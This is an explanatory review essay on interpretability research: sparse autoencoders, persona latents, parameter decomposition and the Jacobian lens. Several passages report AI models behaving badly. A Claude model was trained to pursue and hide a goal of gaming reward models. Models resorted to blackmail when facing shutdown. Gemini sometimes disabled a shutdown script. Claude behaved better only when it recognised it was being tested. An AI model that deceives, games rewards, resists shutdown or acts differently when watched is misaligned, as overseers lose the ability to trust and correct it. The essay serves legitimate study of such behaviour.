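*Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) argues that the disappointing results all came from tasks where researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or steer. There are many good methods for such tasks, but far fewer that can list candidate concepts nobody specified in advance. As an example of the latter, the paper cites work that used SAEs to suggest what makes people click on news headlines. The DeepMind team's one success with SAEs also fits this pattern, since the latents helped them notice that their harmful and harmless prompts differed in irrelevant ways, such as whether they ended in brackets.

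In the most elaborate test of discovery, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a Claude model to have a secret goal and challenged other researchers to find it. The goal was to please reward models, which score answers during training in imitation of human raters. The team first trained Claude on invented documents describing 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as giving recipes higher scores if they contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit 47 of the quirks and to hide why it did so. Claude also began to exploit the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general goal rather than a list of habits.

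Four teams investigated the model without knowing any of this. The three with access to the model's internals and its training data found the goal, but the team that could only chat with the model didn't. The fastest team used an SAE to look for latents that were active on suspicious material, and these latents led the team to the training documents about reward models.

The auditors succeeded, but they needed very little understanding of the model's computation. They used latents to search a large body of text, and read the explanation in the documents they found. Marks and colleagues concluded that a simpler search by meaning, without an SAE, could have found the same documents, although they also identified other uses of SAEs that work better than this kind of search. The exercise was unusually easy in one respect, because the training data stated the quirks outright. A goal that emerged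 from many small influences in training might not be stated in any document.

In a later replication with an open Llama model, Anthropic found that simple methods based only on conversation failed to reveal the goal. A latent related to reinforcement learning was active when the model exploited the quirks. But no auditors took part, so nobody knows whether auditors would have noticed this latent or understood its importance.

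Training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, can unintentionally make it malicious in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI used latents to study this problem in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found that GPT-4o trained on bad advice about car maintenance suggested things like robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

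To find out what had changed inside the model, they used an SAE with 2.1 million latents and worked through the following steps:

1. They ran the model on 44 test prompts before and after the harmful training, and ranked the latents by how much more active they had become.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly made it misaligned.
3. They checked that pushing the other way made the misaligned models behave better.
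4. They read the texts on which the ten latents were most active.

The most effective latent, which the researchers called the "toxic persona" latent, was active on quotations from morally questionable characters and on jailbreaks that tell a model to play a role. Several others were related to sarcasm. This suggests an explanation for why the effects of such narrow training spread. Before the harmful training, the model had learned from ordinary text how bad characters talk. Making the model behave more like these characters is an easy way for training to produce bad car advice, but it would also produce bad advice about money.

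The latents suggested a hypothesis that wasn't obvious from the training data, and steering supported it in both directions. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) backed up the result by finding similar latents in four open models. Steering with a single latent made normal models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. The team also searched a million web documents for the likely source of these latents and found many stories about villains and domination.

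Still, nobody has traced how a latent for bad characters leads to a particular piece of bad advice. The OpenAI researchers say they have a limited understanding of how the latents relate to behaviour, and that improving it may require work on circuits. No single latent reproduced the whole pattern of misbehaviour in any of the trained models. The researchers also describe their case as fairly easy, because they already knew about the misbehaviour, could reproduce it at will and were comparing two very similar models. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour, without using the latents.

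### Predicting behaviour in a new situation

Researchers have tested prediction much less than detection or steering, even though it is closer to what most people mean by understanding. They have used circuits to correctly predict behaviour on new inputs, such as the mistakes GPT-2 Small makes when both names are repeated. For latents, the best evidence comes from safety testing.

In the OpenAI study, the "toxic persona" latent gave an early warning of misalignment. The researchers mixed bad examples into good training data. Models trained on health advice became measurably misaligned when 25% of the data was bad, and models trained on code when 75% was. But the latent was already clearly more active when only 5% of the data was bad and the misalignment score was still zero. It was also more active in a model trained to cheat on coding tasks, which scored zero on the main misalignment test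 but was more deceptive in other tests.

This kind of prediction requires only a correlation between a latent and a type of behaviour. The researchers chose this latent because it was already known to distinguish good models from bad ones, so it might not help to predict a different kind of problem. They did find that the four main persona latents were among the 100 that increased most on the training data alone, without the prompts that reveal the misbehaviour. Someone who read that list carefully might have become suspicious before seeing any bad answers, but would still have had to work out which of the 100 mattered.

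It is harder to predict how a model will behave when it doesn't think anyone is testing it. Network P, which gives medical warnings only on questions that look like a test, is a simple example. Anthropic faced the same problem in a full-scale model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which often recognised that a safety test was artificial. The model's system card (Anthropic's September 2025 report on its safety testing) describes how researchers looked for internal representations related to this recognition and suppressed them during the tests. The measured rate of misaligned behaviour then rose from 0% to about 8%.

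The experiment went beyond labelling these representations by showing that they affect what the model does, but it didn't show how recognising a test leads to better behaviour. Steering could also have damaged the model's judgement in general, or made it less suspicious of situations that deserve suspicion. Mueller and colleagues' results give reason to take such side effects seriously. The 8% should therefore be read as a warning that the original 0% depended partly on the model recognising the tests, not as an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. Testing from the outside could not have shown this dependence as directly.

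Goel and colleagues tried to predict an effect of this kind before steering. They used a test in which an AI assistant learns that it will be shut down and that the person responsible is having an affair. Claude Haiku 4.5 usually recognises this as a test and refuses to blackmail anyone. Among several latents related to desperation, they found one whose connections suggested acting on desperation rather than talking about it. Steering with that latent made the model resort to blackmail, but steering with the others didn't. The result is promising, but it is a single case, and they were predicting the effect of their own intervention. It would be much harder to predict when the model would become desperate without steering.

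### Behaviour over long runs

Almost all the evidence so far concerns a single forward pass or a short answer. AxBench, for example, cut off answers at 128 tokens. Many of the behaviours people worry about develop over thousands of tokens, as a model reasons through a problem, uses tools and reacts to the results.

Even a perfect explanation of one forward pass can predict only the probabilities for the next token. Suppose a model gives a probability of 97% to a token that begins a harmless plan and 3% to one that begins a harmful plan. The software picks a token at random according to these probabilities, so about one run in 33 will begin the harmful plan. That plan then becomes part of the model's input and changes its activations in every later pass, so the explanation of the first pass won't cover them.

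Small errors also add up. If an account of a model predicts 99% of its choices, and the errors are independent, the chance of predicting 500 choices in a row is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. This calculation exaggerates the difficulty of predicting behaviour that doesn't depend on exact wording, since a model can express the same plan in many ways, but understates it if one early mistake changes everything that follows.

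Long reasoning creates another problem because part of the computation runs through the text the model writes. A model may write down an intermediate result and read it again a thousand tokens later. An attribution graph for the later token can show that the model used the earlier text, but explaining why it wrote that text requires another graph, and so on back to the prompt. When a model uses tools, some of the causes of its behaviour are outside the network. If a web search returns a page that changes the model's plan, nobody could have predicted its contents from a list of latents.

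There are also far too many latent activations to read. If 100 latents are active on each token, a 1,000-token answer has 100,000 activations, most of them related to grammar or particular words. In June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson, in *Anthropic Fellows Program*, described a way to reduce this number. They average the residual stream over all the tokens in one turn of a conversation (everything the user or the model writes before the other replies) and train an SAE on these averages. The whole answer then has only about 100 active latents.

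The experiments used Qwen 2.5 7B. In one conversation, a user asks for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9, and the model wrongly answers 95. The most active latents of an ordinary SAE were about digits and arithmetic, whereas the most active turn-averaged latent was related to wrong answers in number puzzles. The method also worked on turns 150 times as long as the average turn in training. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged which list of latents better described a turn, it chose the turn-averaged list 77% of the time. But when it used a list to identify the right turn out of ten, it was correct 74% of the time with the turn-averaged latents and 95% with the ordinary ones, which often include specific words from the turn.

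A turn-averaged SAE gives a better summary of what happened in a turn, but averaging discards the order of events, so it can't show how one step led to the next. Averaging can also hide a brief activation. If a direction is active at strength 10 on a single token out of 1,000, it adds only 0.01 to the average, even if the model changed its plan at that token.

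## How much understanding is needed, and which research could supply it

Researchers who agree on most of this evidence still disagree about what the field should do next. In December 2025, Leo Gao of OpenAI, who had worked on the weight-sparse transformers, argued that researchers should keep trying to understand networks completely. The same week, Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind explained why it had given up on that goal. Others had already argued that complete understanding was the wrong goal.

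### The case for full understanding

In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao mainly argues that we often can't determine from a model's behaviour which of several hypotheses is true. A model that is scheming against its developers may give the same answers as an honest one. He compares studying behaviour to debugging a program by printing messages as it runs. Each message gives the programmer only a little information, and the picture they form may be wrong. With a debugger that shows the program's internal state, they often discover several false assumptions at once.

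He also expects future AI systems to be very different from today's, so he wants knowledge that will still apply to them. Someone who fixes broken software by changing settings until it works doesn't know when it will break again. If we know why a safety method works, we are more likely to notice when that reason no longer holds.

Gao doesn't claim to be close to full understanding, and accepts that it may be impossible. He would test labels by replacing a model's activations with ones simulated from the labels, and circuits by causal scrubbing. In both cases, the model should perform no worse than before. Every existing method gets "a score of precisely zero" on the strongest tests researchers can think of, so they have to use weaker tests and tighten them gradually. But a circuit that passes a stricter test looks no more impressive than an older one that passed an easier test, so researchers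 have less incentive to tighten their tests. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

The zero is awkward for his side because a method that is nearly good enough could score zero just as a hopeless one would. The claim that the field is making progress therefore depends entirely on the weaker tests.

One commenter on the post asked what full understanding would mean. If it means that a person can answer any question about the AI, it is out of reach, because AIs absorb more detail about the world than anyone can hold in mind. Perhaps the person only has to look up the relevant details for each question. But to be certain of the answer, they would also have to show that nothing elsewhere in the network invalidates it, so they would still have to account for all the detail. If the goal is only to give more reliable answers than other methods do, the commenter didn't see why anyone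 should call it ambitious. The commenter had once been more hopeful about reaching this last goal, but self-repair and attention heads that suppress the right answer had made it look hard in practice.

This is a good objection to full understanding by a person, but the commenter explicitly leaves out the option of delegating the work to another system. Mechanistic estimates are an attempt to delegate this part by having a computer account for the details that nobody reads. They don't yet work on a trained network with 432 parameters, so for now the objection stands. The commenter still wanted people to work on Gao's agenda, partly because its results seem more likely to apply to very different AI systems.

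### The case for partial understanding

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from Nanda's team at Google DeepMind, recommends starting from a goal that matters for safety and choosing a "proxy task", a concrete problem on today's models that shows whether the research is getting closer to the goal. It then recommends trying the simplest methods first, such as prompting, probes and reading what the model writes as it reasons. Its main example is the experiment that suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's awareness of being tested. The researchers used one steering direction, derived from a single pair of prompts, and understood very little about how the model worked.

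Another example didn't use the model's internals at all. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving a series of maths problems on a computer, and a message told it that the computer would shut down before it had finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, which looks like an attempt to preserve itself. The team read the model's reasoning and found that it seemed confused, because it couldn't both finish the problems and allow the shutdown. When the researchers made it clear in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. (Palisade Research later found that some OpenAI coding models occasionally resisted even with this instruction.)

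The investigation answered a real safety question with little effort, but it worked because the model's written reasoning was informative. Gao is most worried about models whose words and behaviour both hide what they are doing.

Google DeepMind gives several reasons for abandoning full reverse engineering: SAEs leave an error that shows no sign of disappearing, self-repair makes experiments harder to interpret, and modern models act over many steps with tools. The team spent much of 2024 making SAEs more accurate and regrets not testing them on practical tasks sooner, since nobody knew how small the error had to be or what reducing it would make possible. In a footnote, the team suggests that networks have some readable structure, which explains the main aspects of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It is willing to ignore the tail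 or put limits on its effects.

The team answers "Maybe?" to the objection that this is just giving up. It concedes that this is giving up in a strict sense, and that it can't rule out that the ambitious approach would work with more time. Its members disagree about how much basic science to do. A commenter objected that Newton and Darwin could never have predicted the uses of their discoveries, let alone planned for uses within ten years.

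Another problem came up in the discussion of Gao's post. If developers use a partial signal, such as a lie detector, to decide which models to keep or how to train them, they reward models whose lies the detector misses. Nanda's team gives a similar warning about its own method. A detector that catches only explicit statements such as "I should lie now" could do very well on a proxy task but still fail on real deception.

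### The case against looking for mechanisms

*The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (Hendrycks and Hiscott, 2025), an essay for AI Frontiers, argues that the search for mechanisms rests on a false assumption. It describes AI models as complex systems, like the weather or the brain, whose overall behaviour comes from huge numbers of weak interactions. Meteorologists don't follow individual molecules, and few psychologists explain a decision neuron by neuron.

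The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes. An explanation that a person can keep in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or about a kilobyte, which is roughly a billion times smaller. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if so short an explanation were possible, the model itself could probably have been far smaller. A summary can cover the main patterns, but it loses the rare cases that follow no simple rule, which are often the dangerous ones.

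Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, and call the returns "roughly nonexistent". Saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that supposedly determined a model's answer, sometimes barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A team at DeepMind spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, and the parts it found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott would rather work from the top down with representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. Researchers using this approach look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to properties such as honesty, and then strengthen or weaken those patterns.

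The kilobyte argument isn't very convincing against Gao, who never asks for an explanation that fits in a paragraph. Doctors understand a great deal about the body even though their textbooks are long. The argument about rare cases is much stronger, but it also applies to the alternative. A direction for honesty is also a summary, and Mueller and colleagues found that steering often has effects that the direction's label doesn't describe.

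Hendrycks and Hiscott gave their verdict on the field's record, "roughly nonexistent", in May 2025, before the experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5. That experiment is a clear counterexample if it counts as interpretability. But it used one direction and no circuits, so they could fairly say it was the kind of work they recommend.

### What would change their minds

Everyone in this dispute accepts that current explanations leave most of a large model unexplained. Gao thinks the unexplained part matters because it could contain a dangerous computation. Nanda's team thinks researchers can often do useful work without explaining it. Hendrycks and Hiscott think most of it will never have an explanation that people can use.

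Gao would have good reason to reconsider if the strongest tests still gave scores of zero after years of work, or if simple methods kept catching deliberately planted misbehaviour in one generation of models after another. The second result would especially weaken his case, because much of it depends on simple methods breaking when models change. Nanda's team says it would move in the other direction if a complex method verifiably succeeded on an important task where simpler ones had failed. For Hendrycks and Hiscott, the most relevant evidence would be researchers finding a mechanism in a frontier model using ordinary prompts, then using it to correctly predict the model's behaviour on strange ones.

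They also disagree about how soon research needs to produce results. Nanda's team wants results within about ten years and gives extra weight to the possibility that transformative AI arrives in two to five years. One of Gao's supporters would call an agenda promising if it could produce results with ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI.

Gao classes Anthropic's circuit tracing as an ambitious approach that gives up some rigour to work on larger models. Several other programmes aim at particular gaps in what researchers can explain.

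### Splitting the weights instead of the activations

SAEs and transcoders describe activations, which are the results of a computation. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) points out that such methods can show what was active and what it did, but don't give a standard way to divide the model itself into a small set of reusable mechanisms. If training writes the mechanisms into the weights, it makes sense to look for them there, as parameter decomposition does.

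For example, suppose a layer turns the inputs (x, y) into the outputs (2x + y, y). We can split its weights into two parts that add up to the original. One reads x and writes (2x, 0), and the other reads y and writes (y, y). When y is zero, we can switch off the second part without changing the output. Each part reads from one direction and writes to one direction. Researchers call these parts subcomponents.

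The earliest version of the method stored every part as a list of numbers as long as the whole network's, which took far too much memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced the smaller subcomponents. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, then split up the attention and MLP weights of a small language model with four layers. These weights make up about 28 million of its 67 million parameters, and the researchers left the rest, which convert tokens to vectors and back, as they were. Their method trains the subcomponents to meet these conditions:

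1. Together with a small remainder, the subcomponents add up exactly to the original weights.
2. On each token, the model needs as few of them as possible. A second network learns to predict which ones it needs.
3. The output stays nearly the same when the others are switched off, fully or partly, in any combination.

The last condition matters most because it prevents the method from producing a lookup table. In such a table, each training text would have its own subcomponent, which reproduces the model's output on that text and is switched off everywhere else. If the other subcomponents may be left partly on, thousands of such subcomponents would interfere with each other and ruin the output. Nobody can test every combination, so training uses random combinations as well as ones chosen to damage the output as much as possible.

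This condition should also let researchers combine explanations. If one set of subcomponents explains the model's output on one text and another set explains it on a second text, the two sets together should explain the output on both. A mathematician commenting on Gao's post had asked whether every small region of the data might have its own explanation even though no explanation covers all the data. Bushnaq and colleagues are trying to find subcomponents that avoid this problem.

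The method produced about 10,000 working subcomponents, and the model needs an average of 205 of them per token. When the researchers made room for eight times as many subcomponents, the number in use hardly changed, whereas the number of transcoder latents grew roughly in line with the space available. This is an advantage over SAEs, whose latents keep splitting as the SAEs get larger. The subcomponents were about as easy to interpret as ordinary transcoder latents once the researchers ignored cases where a subcomponent was only slightly important.

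Some subcomponents also make attention easier to explain. In the second layer, a single pair of subcomponents, spread over several heads, accounts for much of the attention to recent tokens in all of those heads. Researchers who analysed only whole heads would have missed this, and would normally have called one head a previous-token head because it attends mostly to the previous token.

The decomposition is still far from exact. With only the needed subcomponents switched on, the model's loss rises from 2.71 to at least 2.94, so the typical probability of the correct token falls from about 6.7% to at most 5.3%. The original model had reached a loss of 2.94 after about an eighth of its training.

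The worst-case tests are more worrying. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the most damaging way to switch off supposedly unneeded subcomponents, and measured how far the model's predictions moved on a scale where zero means no change. The figure was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 25 after 160 steps, by which point the predictions were completely ruined. They don't know how much resistance to such attacks is enough. They argue that requiring perfect resistance would be too strict, because an attacker can add up tiny effects from many irrelevant parts, but they think the method can do much better.

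One of their circuits illustrates the effect of the stricter test. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 55%. A graph of 14 subcomponents reproduces this prediction when everything else is fully off, but fails completely under worst-case combinations. For a shorter version of the same text, a graph chosen under worst-case combinations had 162 subcomponents. Many of the small circuits in the literature might also grow if researchers tested them this strictly.

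Bushnaq and colleagues also edited the model by hand. They picked a subcomponent that was active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)" and changed what it writes, so that the model would predict the surprised face ":o" instead. The edit worked, with some side effects. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples did better. Fine-tuning on ten examples had fewer side effects nearby but more in unrelated text. The researchers admit that they chose an easy case.

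Their graphs don't give a full explanation either. A graph records how strongly one part influenced another but not the rule that connects them, so nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Progress would mean a decomposition of a larger model that withstands much longer searches for damaging combinations, and explanations of separate texts that still work when researchers combine them. Correctly predicting an edit's side effects would be even better evidence, because a trained edit can succeed without anyone understanding it.

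### Letting AI agents do the experiments

Bushnaq and colleagues traced only small parts of a few graphs by hand and hope to automate the rest. Other researchers already use AI agents to write and test labels, as Tigges and colleagues did with neurons. Automation is meant to supply the labour a full account would require.

The 10,000 subcomponents form about 50 million pairs. At one minute per pair, a person working nonstop would need about 95 years to examine them all, while 1,000 agents working at the same speed would need about five weeks. The same agents would need more than 850,000 years to examine every pair of latents in the largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku. Agents could make it practical to study a small model exhaustively, but for a large one they would still need a good way to decide what to check.

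Automation also repeats mistakes at scale. In Bushnaq and colleagues' model, two subcomponents tend to be active right after the first token of a text, whatever the text is about. The automatic labels didn't mention this pattern, presumably because the labeller searched for a shared meaning. A person noticed it, but nobody will check most of the labels in a catalogue of millions. An agent that both proposes an explanation and chooses the tests may also choose tests that are easy to pass.

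Google DeepMind lists agents that can carry out investigations among the field's recent successes. It suggests testing them on models that have a hidden goal known to the models' makers. This is a good test only if the agents can't find the goal some other way. In Anthropic's version for human auditors, searching the training documents was enough to find it.

A convincing result would be an agent that explains part of a model and then correctly predicts the effects of interventions someone else chose. It should do better than an equally capable agent without access to the model's internals, since a clever agent can guess a lot from the model's behaviour. The agent should also say when it doesn't know, because a catalogue with gaps is better than one containing confident explanations of noise.

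### Training a model to describe activations

A reader with a correct list of active latents must still work out what they mean together. Some researchers therefore train a language model to describe an activation vector in ordinary sentences. An activation oracle takes an activation and a question, such as "What is the model thinking about?", and is trained to answer using examples with known answers.

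A natural-language autoencoder needs no such examples. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The closer the rebuilt vector is to the original, the higher their reward. The design resembles an SAE with a paragraph of text in place of the latents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that the descriptions become more informative during training, even though the reward doesn't measure how good the explanations are. They have also used the method to audit models.

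Part of the description may be invented. Suppose an activation comes from a conversation about a safety test, and the description is "The model recognises a safety test and plans to deceive the examiners". The words "safety test" might be enough to reconstruct the activation accurately. If the claim about deception neither helps nor harms the reconstruction, training does not penalise it. An oracle may similarly recognise the topic correctly from the activation and then guess what a model would probably think about it. Readers are likely to believe such guesses because they are fluent and specific.

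One could test each claim in a description separately by deleting it (for example, "plans to deceive the examiners"), rebuilding the activation from the shorter description, and checking whether the vector changes. If it does, putting each version into the model should produce behaviour that differs in the way the deleted words suggest. Even this might not be enough, because the two language models could come to use certain phrases as a private code, with meanings different from ours.

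The most useful result would be a measurement of how often a method's descriptions mention facts or goals that are absent from the model. Researchers could plant facts or goals in some models and not in others, then count how often the descriptions mention them in each group. A method that flags a hidden goal in 90% of models that have one is of little use for auditing if it also flags one in 30% of those that don't. If one model in 100 had such a goal, about 97% of the alarms would be false.

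### Which words a model is ready to say

Anthropic's researchers have also developed a method that outputs only single words, which leaves less room for invention. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues look for the part of an activation that makes the model more likely to say a particular word, now or later.

To do this, they nudge the numbers in an activation vector h mathematically and calculate how the model's final vector would change, at the same token and at every later one. If raising one number by 0.1 raises a number in the final vector by 0.03, the rate of change is 0.3. A table of all these rates is called a Jacobian, so the method is called the Jacobian lens. The researchers average the table over 1,000 texts to get a matrix J for each layer. They then calculate, leaving out some rescaling,

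word scores = W × J × h

where W is the matrix that the model itself uses to turn its final vector into scores for each token. The average is important. In a question about the number of legs a spider has, the activation for "spider" may push the model towards saying "8". Over many texts, it should mostly make the model more likely to talk about spiders.

Only a few of these word directions are strongly active at once, typically around 25. The researchers call this part of activation space the J-space. They compare it to the "global workspace" that some neuroscientists think makes information available to many parts of the brain at once. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) explains the contrast between this information and other processing with the example of a person who can describe a plan to go shopping but not the circuits that control their posture. The paper takes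 no position on whether models have subjective experience. Two neuroscientists, Dehaene and Naccache, explain in their commentary *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace* (2026) that Anthropic changed the paper partly in response to their questions.

The experiments mostly used Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Swapping the direction for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions with a hidden intermediate step, such swaps produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

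Gurnee and colleagues then checked whether the J-space matters more than other parts of the activations. They built a vector for each concept without using the lens and split it into a part inside the J-space and a remainder outside it. In one test, they asked the model to think of an item, such as a sport, and then name it. They counted a swap as successful if the new item was among the model's five most likely answers. In the other test, they asked a two-step question, and the new answer had to be the model's most likely one.

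| What the researchers swapped | Naming an item | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|
| The lens's own word directions | 88% | 60% |
| The part of the concept vector in the J-space | 59% | 61% |
| The remainder | 5% | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The part in the J-space accounted for only about 6–7% of the concept vector's variation in the naming test, and typically 10–15% in the other test. This is good evidence that a small part of the activations has a special role in what the model can report and reason with. It also shows that judging a tool by how much of the activations it covers can be misleading.

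The lens has also been useful for auditing. It showed "reward" and "bias" in the Claude model that Marks and colleagues had trained to do what reward models rate highly, even on prompts such as "What is 17 times 23?" An older method that applies W directly to the activation found neither word. In a test that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail someone, the lens showed words such as "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for these words reduced how often the model said it was being tested from 71% to 3%, and increased blackmail attempts from none to 13 in 180 runs.

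The most impressive test checked a prediction of the theory. If a model reasons with things it might say, then training it to say something when asked should change how it reasons when nobody asks. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to reflect on ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task with a question. They then tested it without interruptions, in cases where an agent had made up a software bug and had to report on its work. The model's average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale from 0 to 1. Removing the directions for ethics-related words, such as "honestly" and "truth", raised it back to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing such directions reversed less of the improvement. The theory still led to a new way of changing a model's behaviour, which few labels or circuits have done.

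### What the model can't report

Much of the model's processing doesn't go through the J-space. In one experiment, researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then identified the passage as French and, when asked for a famous author in the same language, named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it could still detect an inserted French sentence. So the model has information about the passage's language that guides its writing but isn't available for its reports.

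Something similar happens when Claude breaks lines of text at a regular width. It must keep track of the line's length, but no numbers appear in the J-space while it does this. When the researchers asked how long a line was, numbers did appear and Claude answered 46. Swapping the numbers in the forties for ones in the sixties changed the answer to 65 but did not change where Claude broke its lines.

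The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variation in the model's activations. When the researchers removed its ten most active directions at every token across a wide range of layers, Sonnet 4.5 could hardly answer two-step questions, but it did about as well as before on multiple-choice questions, judging sentiment and finding answers in a text. Its performance on maths problems fell much less when it could write out its working, presumably because it could then keep the intermediate results in its written output.

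Asking a model to explain itself therefore can't reveal everything it does, even if it answers honestly. Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that monitoring the J-space is enough for safety, because training could make a harmful behaviour so automatic that it bypasses the J-space. The lens also works poorly for ideas that have no one-token name, and some of its readings make no sense. It doesn't show how the words fit together either, so "spider", "legs" and "eight" could belong to a correct thought or a confused one.

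Both sides of the argument about full understanding can use these results. Nanda's team can point out that a partial method that needs few resources found several things that were not apparent from the models' behaviour. Gao can reply that the method works on the part of the model that is easiest to put into words, and that a dangerous tendency might be in another part.

To settle which of them is closer to the truth, researchers would need to know in advance which behaviours go through the J-space. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no rule for this beyond a rough distinction between flexible and automatic tasks. A rule that correctly sorted new tasks would be progress. A more direct test would be to train a harmful behaviour into a model for longer and longer, and check whether the lens stops detecting it before the behaviour becomes obvious.
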